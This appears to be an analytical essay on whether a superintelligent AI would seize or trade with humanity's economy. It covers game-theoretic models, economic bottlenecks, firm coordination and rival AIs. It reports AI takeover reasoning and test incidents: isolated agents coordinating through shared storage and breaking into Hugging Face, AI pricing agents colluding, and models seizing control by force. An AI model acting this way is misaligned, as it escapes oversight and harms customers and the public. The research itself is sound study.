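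Thompson then considers a case in which people cannot exit, either because there is only one AI or because several collude. Only the AI now has choices to make, and it can buy, seize or tax. A tax here is a theft that leaves people enough to make further production worthwhile. The AI's payoffs have the same letters and ranking as before. Seizure still reduces its later takings to s, but now because people who have lost everything produce less. People lose H in every period after a seizure and h in every period under the tax. Thompson takes the reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with lasting control of a country has a stake in its output.

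### Taxing or seizing

With or without rivals, the AI faces the same calculation. If it takes a moderate amount in every period for ever, its takings are worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ).

If it seizes everything now, it gets S at once and s in each later period, which is worth

S + δs/(1 − δ).

The moderate course is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to Thompson's condition:

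δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The same condition is easier to interpret in the form δ(T − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ S − T. The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets today by seizing everything. The left-hand side is the present value of all the tax it gives up later.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The AI taxes if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing is worth 190. At a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing is worth 110.

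Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. If a period is one year, the 0.78 threshold requires little patience, since even an agent that demanded a return of 28% a year to wait would meet it. If people's output took a decade to respond to a seizure, a period would be ten years, and the AI could discount the future by no more than about 2.5% a year to meet the same threshold.

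A long life doesn't guarantee patience, either. An AI that could double its factories every year would value zinc next year half as much as zinc now, because it could invest zinc now and have twice as much by then. Its discount factor would in effect be 0.5, and it would seize everything. An AI that expected people to switch it off next month might do the same.

People are safe in this model only while they are hard to replace, because the result also depends on s, the amount the AI can still get after ruining everyone. If robots could take over some of the mining and raise s from 10 to 20, the AI would need a discount factor of 0.875 before it preferred to tax. If s reached 30, no AI would prefer taxing, however patient it was.

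Even when the condition holds, it is an argument only against ruin, not domination. Law restrains the AI only in the game where people can punish it. When the AI has neighboring rivals, it takes zinc without paying. As sole ruler, it also does this and sets a tax that nobody can repeal. Thompson acknowledges how little this protects people. The paper applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people, concluding that it would feed them, give them medical care and educate them if doing so raised their output over time.

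Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power. It could set rules for itself, promising a fixed tax, a cap on its share or a fair hearing before it took anything. People might then feel secure enough to produce more, and the AI could collect more in the long run.

A stake in other people's output restrains an agent only if the agent bears the loss when that output falls. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated its victims' assets and used them to find more victims, many of them rich merchants. Foreign traders became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The Inquisition was fairly independent of the crown, so it could keep the gains while the country bore most of the damage. A superintelligence made up of many loosely connected parts might behave the same way.

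### Payment before production

In Thompson's last game, the AI meets people only once, so it has no future gains from them to protect. People move first and can mine either a large stock of zinc or just enough for their own use. If they mine a large stock, the AI's payoff is S if it steals the zinc, E if it buys it, and I if it ignores it and does something else. S is the highest, so the AI steals, and people suffer their worst loss, H.

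If people mine only what they need, the AI gains only s by stealing, which is less than the I it could gain by spending its time elsewhere. Or it could pay people now for zinc that they will mine later. Zinc worth E on delivery is worth βE to the AI now, where β is its discount factor over the waiting time. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E. For example, if the zinc is worth 50 to the AI and its next-best activity is worth 20, β has to be at least 0.4. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they had. If the AI is too impatient to pay in advance, it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence.

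The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Under the model's payoffs, people who receive payment in advance do better than people who pay tax forever, although Thompson describes people's welfare as falling from each game to the next.

People do so well partly because Thompson gives the AI so few moves. It can't force them to mine more by threatening to hurt them, although an agent this strong would surely think of that. It also can't take back what it has paid. That assumption is realistic for medicine people have already swallowed, but such an agent could take back gold stored in a vault.

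Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. People could pay it to pollute less if the costs of making and enforcing the deal were low enough. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that already had everything it wanted.

### An AI that cannot control what it builds

Thompson assumes that the AI is strong enough to control any lesser AIs that work for it. Gans (2018) drops that assumption in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* and finds a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on courts or human labour.

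Gans builds on the "jungle" economy by economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In most economic models people exchange what they own, but in the jungle agents are ranked by strength, and each can take everything from anyone weaker. The stronger agent loses nothing by taking, and the weak cannot join forces. If an AI has the highest rank and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them.

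A new AI, however, would start at the bottom and have to spend resources to gain strength. Suppose ten people, ranked from weakest to strongest, own 10 tonnes of steel each. Overtaking the weakest requires no steel, and overtaking each further person requires 1 tonne more than the last. The AI robs all ten, because even overtaking the strongest requires only 9 tonnes and yields 10. If each person instead requires 3 tonnes more than the last, the AI spends 0, 3, 6 and 9 tonnes to overtake four people and then stops, because it would have to spend 12 tonnes to take the fifth person's 10. Gans shows more generally that the AI takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more than the AI spends on it. The AI can only spend what it already has, so someone must be weak or trusting enough to let it gain its first resources without spending any.

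Gans then assumes that an AI can gain strength only by building a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so in the jungle it would take everything its maker owned. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would expect to end up with no paperclips, so it would leave the specialist switched off. It would face the same problem that worries pessimists, that nobody can reliably control a more powerful AI. It could still build AIs that specialise in research, because they would not be strong enough to rob it. But the paperclip AI would be unable to take anything by force, so it would have to get its resources through voluntary trade.

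Gans notes that this argument would fail if an AI could improve itself without creating a separate agent and keep its original goal as it learned. Its own growth would then pose no threat to it, and it could take everything.

A superintelligence might also be better than people at giving its creations the right goals. Gans answers that a power-seeking specialist could never be certain that it had done enough, so it would keep gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. That is plausible for some designs. But the argument holds only if the superintelligence has not solved a problem people are already working on, and it might hold back for a few years and then solve it. It might also gain strength without building anything, if a government put it in charge of the power grid.

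### What people would still have to sell

Thompson's games and Salib and Goldstein's small trades depend on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. Both papers defend this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less to make that good than its trading partner would. Trade can therefore be worthwhile even when one partner is better at everything.

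Suppose that in one day a computer chip running an AI can produce either 10 engineering designs or, by directing mining robots, 5 tonnes of zinc. A person can produce either a hundredth of a design or 1 tonne of zinc. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 designs for each tonne it mines, while the person gives up only a hundredth of a design. If they trade at 1 design per tonne, the AI can get 50 tonnes for 50 designs. Mining that much itself would take 10 chip-days, in which it could make 100 designs. Trading therefore leaves the AI 50 designs ahead, and the miners are far better off as well.

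Both sides gain from trade, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the person's gain will cover the cost of living. Suppose a chip-day costs $1,000 and the AI can mine a tonne of zinc for $200. It will then pay no more than $200 a day to a person who mines a tonne a day. If the cost of a chip-day falls to $10, the most it will pay is $2. The person still has a comparative advantage in zinc, but cannot live on the wage if a day's food costs $10, perhaps because AIs are bidding for farmland to cover with solar panels.

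*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a general version of this ceiling. The model assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Wages then tend towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. People who do work that nobody has chosen to automate earn less than that, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

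Restrepo also explains why people and AIs would not specialise in different kinds of work without competing. If people did all of some essential kind of work, it would hold back the whole economy, because the number of people is fixed while the number of chips keeps growing. AIs would therefore move into that work too. Similarly, in textbook trade theory, a very large country that trades with a tiny one may make both of the goods they trade, and its costs then set the prices.

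As the economy grows with the supply of chips, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day perform 10⁵⁴. The estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so even at the higher figure, the brains of all living people would together perform fewer than 10²⁸.

A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs. If total wages fell below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to earn. Some workers could still lose out even if the total rose, and the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo answers that people would collect the rents on scarce land,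 so wages and rents together would still rise, but this assumes that people still own the land.

Whether an AI gains from employing people also depends on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI short of chips gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, more efficiently, and would have a reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, but that could take a long time.

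People might still have things to sell after their labour had lost most of its value. An AI that wanted land for a data centre might lose less by buying it than by fighting over it, especially if the owners could wreck the site first. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources would keep the peace only until the AI had bought what it wanted. Leasing would keep the trade going longer than selling, because the AI would have to renew the lease every year.

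An AI may also find it worthwhile to pay for people's consent. Where courts and planning offices work, a builder needs the owner's signature and a permit. An AI that people regarded as a legitimate owner would need fewer guards and suffer less sabotage. An AI trained on human writing might even prefer that people perform certain tasks. Salib and Goldstein mention this possibility but call it speculative.

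However, a landowner can charge for a signature only if the AI would be worse off building without it. A family that leases a field to an AI has an income only as long as the AI would rather pay the rent than take the field. If the AI no longer needs the family's work, its reason to keep paying must be that courts could punish it, other AIs would object, or the family could cause trouble.

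## The case that physical and organisational limits would hold it back

An AI with every reason to take over an economy might still be unable to do so quickly, because an economy depends on more than intelligence. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, electricity, a reliable crew and furnaces that take years to build. An AI that knew how to make better steel would still have to obtain all of these.

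### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but took decades to spread. They think the word "superintelligence" confuses capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is how far it can change the world. They argue that people's power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. Someone born 20,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern engineer but could not have built a suspension bridge, because they had no steel, no surveying instruments and nobody to teach them the mathematics.

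If an AI's power comes from the tools it can use, people can limit that power by withholding them. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends methods that engineers already use, such as audits, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that forecasts electricity demand would not have access to the controls that switch off a substation.

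But the history of tools also supports the other side. Chimpanzees live among the same ore and timber as people and have never built a bridge, so it takes intelligence to turn resources into tools. An AI that started with few tools could earn or borrow some and design the rest. Capability is different from power, but it tends to produce power eventually. The two sides disagree mainly about how long that would take and whether anyone could interrupt it.

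In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. Narayanan divided the chain into stages in slides for a World Bank conference: researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and people and organisations slowly adapt their work to the products. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

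Unreliability slows the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, if it never catches its own errors. Such errors are a serious obstacle for the AI agents running shops in 2026, but a superintelligence would presumably check its work.

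### One slow step

Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop. Design and calculation take nine of those years, and charging and discharging prototypes to see how they age takes the other. If an AI did the design and calculation instantly, development would take one year. That is ten times faster, but greater intelligence could not speed it up further while the ageing test still took a year.

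Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers with many processors in 1967. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI can speed up the work that takes 90% of a process's time, making that work ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster. A hundredfold gain makes the whole process 9.2 times faster, and a thousandfold gain 9.9 times. Moderately good AI therefore provides most of the benefit, and superintelligence adds little more.

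A tenfold advantage is still enormous if nobody else has it. A battery company that needs one year where its rivals need ten will soon outcompete them all. And the law limits how fast each project runs, but not how many can run at once. An agent could age a thousand designs in the same year if it could get a thousand test racks.

The calculation also assumes that the slow step can't be shortened. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out in the laboratory, often over months. If a better method cut the battery test from a year to six months, the ceiling would rise from ten times to twenty.

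Some steps are slow only because of the law. The months an application spends in a regulator's queue, for example, depend on staffing and procedure. An agent with influence over the regulator could shorten that wait, but not a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years. Delays created by rules therefore limit the agent only as long as those rules hold.

### Bottlenecks in science and AI research

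Scientists already report bottlenecks like these. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, more than 2,600 specialised AI models and survey answers from over 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would raise output by about 18% if every part of the work benefited equally. But nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to an interview with one of the study's leaders (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

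Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar imbalance in what academics ask ChatGPT to do. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Even so, 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

Pure mathematics doesn't depend on laboratory experiments, and progress there has been startling. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes how a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Weeks earlier, betting markets had expected a proof in 2035. The bottleneck argument is therefore weak for work that consists entirely of thinking, which includes much of finance and law.

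AI research lies somewhere between, since it needs both ideas and large experiments on scarce computers. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code was 25% in October 2024, and that AI agents and developers finished one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year before. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration from end to end.

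*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports internal figures from Google DeepMind. By September, AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

A month after the report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help might be keeping progress from slowing down.

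A steady pace now is also weak evidence of a steady pace later. Automating 90% of a process can speed it up at most tenfold. Automating 99% raises the limit to a hundredfold, and automating 99.9% raises it to a thousandfold. Automating the last few human steps would therefore increase the speed far more than automating the first few, so a lab might see little acceleration and then, shortly afterwards, a great deal.

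### What nobody can predict

Some events are hard to predict, however clever the forecaster. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout, typing 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one, because the model was chaotic, and in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions adds only about 20 days to a useful forecast, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

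Other people can also make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random. If a tax office picks the firms it audits by a fair lottery, no agent, however intelligent, can work out which ones it will pick. In a market, acting on a forecast can make it less useful, since an agent that buys copper because it expects a shortage pushes up the price and alerts everyone else.

All this is a reason to doubt intricate plots that depend on knowing how millions of people will behave in five years' time, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could make money. Ignoring fees, an agent that wins 51% of even-money bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them, without needing to be confident about any single bet. An agent can also react quickly instead of forecasting, or keep reserves for bad luck. Control reduces the need for prediction too, since an agent that sets the price of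 electricity does not have to forecast it.

### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy everything they need from one another, and why, if companies are useful, one giant company does not employ everyone. His answer was that both markets and managers cost something to use. A restaurant that buys bread has to find a baker, agree on a price and complain about late deliveries, while one that employs a baker has to supervise them. As the business school IMD (2026) summarises it, a firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out in the market.

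Management becomes more expensive as a firm grows. Messages lose detail as they pass through more people, and employees pursue their own careers. Head office struggles to learn what only the people on the spot know, a difficulty that Friedrich Hayek thought fatal to central planning. If a superintelligence faced the same problems, it might run an excellent company and still find it cheaper to leave most of the economy to others.

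*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models when AI would escape this limit. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. The model separates competence, how well agents perform tasks, from coordination, how well they work together.

Their worked example starts with 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score only 1 at each task but are very good at helping others cooperate. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores:

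L = 2/(1/coding + 1/writing).

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. Infinite coding skill would raise this only to 2, because the coder's weak writing would still limit the work, just as the ageing test limits the battery. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. A team of people can therefore beat an AI that is better than most of them individually.

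Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Write m for the number of workers and c for their average coordination score. Output per worker in the example is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because workers divide their attention among more colleagues. Output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members. Competence does not appear in that expression, so a firm of brilliant workers should be no larger than a firm of mediocre ones.

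The coders and writers have a c of 0.75, which gives a best size of six. At 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each additional worker raises the output of the others by more than the extra coordination reduces it. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative".

They then let firms rent any number of identical AI copies at a fixed price and sell to either a very large market or a small one that buys at most 200 units.

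| Kind of AI | Skill at tasks | Coordination | AI firms in the large market | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | About the human average | About the human average | About 7 copies each | All employed, on lower wages |
| Supercompetent | Above every person | Below 1 | About 7 copies each | Coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative | Not above every person | Above 1 | One giant firm | Specialists employed, some coordinators not |
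| Superintelligence | Above every person | Above 1 | One giant firm | Specialists employed in the small market, coordinators unemployed |

On this account, an AI that surpassed everyone at every task could still work in firms of seven, while an AI with modest skills that coordinated extremely well could take over a large market. For an agent made up of millions of copies to dominate an economy, the copies would therefore need to share a goal and also work together without the losses that hold back large organisations such as ministries and multinationals.

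A giant firm in the model does not dominate anything, because Imas and colleagues assume that every industry is competitive. The firm only breaks even, and a newcomer would replace it if it charged too much. A real newcomer would have trouble doing this, since it would need to start at enormous size to match the incumbent's costs. The model also assumes unlimited copies at a fixed price, which leaves out any shortage of chips or electricity. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press account of the research, lists regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limited computing power as possible obstacles to such a firm emerging.

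Today's AI teams fall well short of the threshold. According to the same account, their output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They also cite tests in which adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%.

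Imas and colleagues also describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test was graded, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, since the agents did not do their assigned work. A regulator might be more worried that hundreds of them acted together. The break-in also happened during testing, which counts against the view that risks arise only once people deploy an AI.

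Coase's rule depends on the cost of using markets as well as the cost of managing, and AI could reduce both. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts a competitive market of small, specialised agents connected by common standards. Linking each of 100 suppliers to every other takes 4,950 separate arrangements, but only 100 connections if they all adopt one standard. Which prediction is right depends on whether AI reduces the cost of managing more than the cost of using markets, and there is little evidence so far about either.

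### How much delay would be enough

Pessimists can accept nearly all of this and reply that bottlenecks only delay the outcome. Robots could replace the crews at the steelworks and then build more robots. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas and the economist Phil Trammell discussed a machine-only economy that would be largely a closed loop, because machines would create no demand for human services such as a barista's. Such an economy would still be limited by ore and energy, but no longer by people's cooperation.

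If an agent started with 10,000 robots and their number doubled every year, it would have about ten billion after 20 years. If the number doubled every three months, reaching ten billion would take five years. Halfway through either period, the agent would have only about a thousandth of the final total, so a legislature that waited for a clearly alarming number would have used up most of its time to act.

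The EU's AI Act took just over three years to go from the European Commission's proposal, in April 2021, to coming into force in August 2024. If it takes another year to notice the problem and a further year to hire inspectors, a government needs roughly five years to respond. It would have time to correct a bad first attempt if the build-up lasted 20 years, but not if it lasted five. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model to develop the next one, 虎嗅网 reports. That might be enough time to test a model, but it is too short to pass legislation.

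How much of the delay is useful also depends on how early the warning comes. In one version of the model by Imas and colleagues, AI coordination improves gradually, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85. Firms without people then undercut the human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Nobody could have predicted this from employment figures. Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment or market structure, and recommends tracking how well agents coordinate.

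Physical bottlenecks delay an agent much less if it does not need to build anything. A steelworks takes years to construct, but an owner can hand over control of an existing one in an afternoon. An agent that persuaded ministers to let it allocate the country's steel could use every existing furnace, and the main limit on its power would be whether the people who ran the furnaces followed its instructions.

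## The case that rival AI systems would check one another

An AI agent that wanted ministers to put it in charge of a country's steel would find this harder if ten other agents of similar ability were advising the same ministers. Each agent could check the others' forecasts, and would have a reason to, because they would be competing for the same steel. Some researchers expect the economy to have many capable AIs like this, with none in control. The other AIs would then be people's main protection against any one of them.

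### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer Eric Drexler set out an early version of this position in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). According to a summary in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to its own task, than from a single agent. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and another to plan trials. None of them would need goals beyond its task.

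Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AGI, which they think might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. They think this largely because a top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialised agents.

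*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) says the familiar picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) predicts societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. It compares their emergence to earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms. That comparison fits poorly with the idea that AI systems would check one another, because the cells of a body mostly serve one organism.

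AI agents can be numerous without being rivals, just as a company's many departments all answer to one board. Tomašev and colleagues expect some groups of agents to act as coherent entities, as corporations do, and warn that a general intelligence could form this way without anyone noticing. They suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The consultant Mark Neely adds, in *Agent networks* (2026), that if a network's ability comes from how its agents are connected, a named person should be responsible for those connections. Whoever controls those connections could control everything the agents do.

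A population of AIs would therefore protect people only if no system were far ahead of the rest, the rivals did not collude, and people shared in the benefits of the rivalry. If five AIs have equal resources, for example, an attacker faces opponents with four times as much in total. But a small lead could compound until one AI has 60% of all the resources, and then the other four could not match it even together.

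### Whether a market removes bad machines

Competition might also weed out AIs that misbehave. A firm that bought a wasteful AI would lose money, so it would stop buying that kind. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this happens.

In their model, firms buy machines and electricity, and software in each machine divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Every machine wears out after one period, so each has to build one replacement to keep the number steady, and the rest of its output can go to people. If a small software error makes a few machines build 1.01 replacements each and slightly fewer goods, the new machines inherit the error. This variant then multiplies faster than the others, even though it has no plan and no hostility to anyone.

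If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the market stops the variant from spreading. The variant's price falls, firms that own such machines use them less, and the variant reproduces so slowly that it dies out. Firms do this only to make money. Ely and Szentes prove that under perfect transparency the efficient arrangement, which gives people as many goods as possible, survives any small change of this kind.

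Usually, however, buyers can judge a machine only by imperfect evidence of its output, so a slightly faulty machine looks much like a good one. Ely and Szentes show that as an error gets smaller, the market penalty for it shrinks much faster than the advantage it gives in copying. Suppose, for illustration, that an error of size x brings a copying advantage of x and a market penalty of 50x². An error of 10% brings an advantage of 10% and a penalty of 50%, so it disappears. An error of 1% brings a penalty of only 0.5%, so it spreads. Evidence a hundred times as sharp would raise the penalty to 5,000x², which is enough to stop the 1% error, but an error of 0.01% would still spread.

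Once a faulty machine becomes the norm, another small error can build on it. According to Ely and Szentes, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This happens without a leading AI or collusion, so rivalry alone does not guarantee that people share in its benefits.

The result gives no timescale. In the example with the weaker penalty, machines with the 1% error have a net advantage of 0.5%, so their numbers double relative to the others in about 139 generations. That is nearly three centuries if a generation lasts two years, but less than three years if AI systems train their successors every week. The model also leaves out government. An inspector who measured how machines divided their output, and withdrew any that drifted too far, could interrupt the process at any stage.

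### Why competitors might not compete

Economists study collusion with a pricing game named after the 19th-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two shops sell identical phone chargers that cost them $10 each. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between them if the prices are equal. No customer will pay more than $20.

If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 chargers and makes a profit of $500 a day. If one cuts its price to $19, it sells all 100 and makes $900, while the other makes nothing. The other then has a reason to charge $18, and the cuts continue until the price is close to $10, which benefits customers but leaves the shops with almost no profit.

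The calculation changes if both shops expect a price cut to start a permanent price war. Cutting the price then earns $900 once and nothing afterwards, while staying at $20 is worth $500/(1 − δ), where δ is the shop's discount factor from one day to the next. Staying at $20 is at least as profitable if δ is about 0.44 or more. Economists call this tacit collusion because the shops can keep prices high without communicating.

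More competitors make collusion harder, but not by much if they are patient. With four shops, each earns $250 a day at the high price, and δ has to be at least 0.72. With a hundred shops, each earns $10 a day, and δ has to be at least 0.989. That still requires little patience, since even a shop that values a dollar a year from now at only about two cents today would meet it. In practice, a hundred shops would have more trouble agreeing on a price and noticing who had cut it.

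Patience makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each shop expects the other to charge close to cost, both doing so is also a stable outcome.

### How AI sellers set prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight AI agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

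Shops that compete hard also end up charging the same price, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. The prices must also be above the competitive level, and Anthropic doesn't report price levels for these games. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) measures price levels in a market with four AI sellers and no communication between them.

Each seller in Lee's game had costs of 1.00 per unit. Customers had some preference between products, so a seller that charged slightly more than its rivals still kept some customers. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four businesses would have charged 2.05. If the other three sellers charged 2.05, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would have raised its own profit by about 70% and reduced each rival's by more than half. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices and wrote themselves short notes. Nobody told them how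 demand worked or mentioned competitors' strategies.

Lee used the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning at the lowest setting, and tested 11 combinations. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds. The results below cover the last 50 rounds, on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

| Sellers | Average profit score | Average price | Games near monopoly profit, out of 20 |
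|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 |
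| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were mixed together mattered more. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every game, higher than any other model's average. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs, so a market that started high tended to stay high. DeepSeek sellers competed fairly hard among themselves but settled at much higher prices alongside Gemini.

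The market with one of each model had the most encouraging results for customers. Half of its games ended near the competitive price, and customers kept 94% of what they stood to gain from competition over monopoly. But this is only one mixture, played 20 times. None of the effects of mixing was statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, although the effect of mixing all four models passed a secondary test.

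A low profit score does not always mean that sellers are competing. The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, which left those customers worse off than a cartel would have.

In an earlier experiment, Fish and colleagues found that innocent-looking differences in agents' instructions could also change prices substantially. The experiment, described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), compared two sets of instructions over 300 rounds. One emphasised avoiding anything that would undermine profitability. The other mentioned aggressive pricing and pointed out that undercutting a competitor could increase sales. Lee used a shortened version of the first set, so different instructions might have given different results.

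Collusion can also outlast the conditions that produced it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), five AI sellers that could chat with one another traded for 20 hours under pressure from a simulated chief executive to raise margins. All five ended up asking the same price. When the researchers removed the pressure, the price stayed the same for the next ten hours in all five sessions, even when they erased the sellers' memories and the chat. The sellers read the public record of trades and matched the price.

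Lee cites a study that found something similar outside the laboratory. Margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machines, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors to propose common prices.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

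Rival AI systems might fight instead of colluding, which could be worse for everyone else. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions for one shared piece of software and let them work for up to four hours. It repeated this 120 times for each of several models. A run could end with all three copies accepting a truce, one shutting out the others, or all but one giving up.

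With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs, however, Mythos 5 had already won by force before it reversed course and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can act forcefully sooner.

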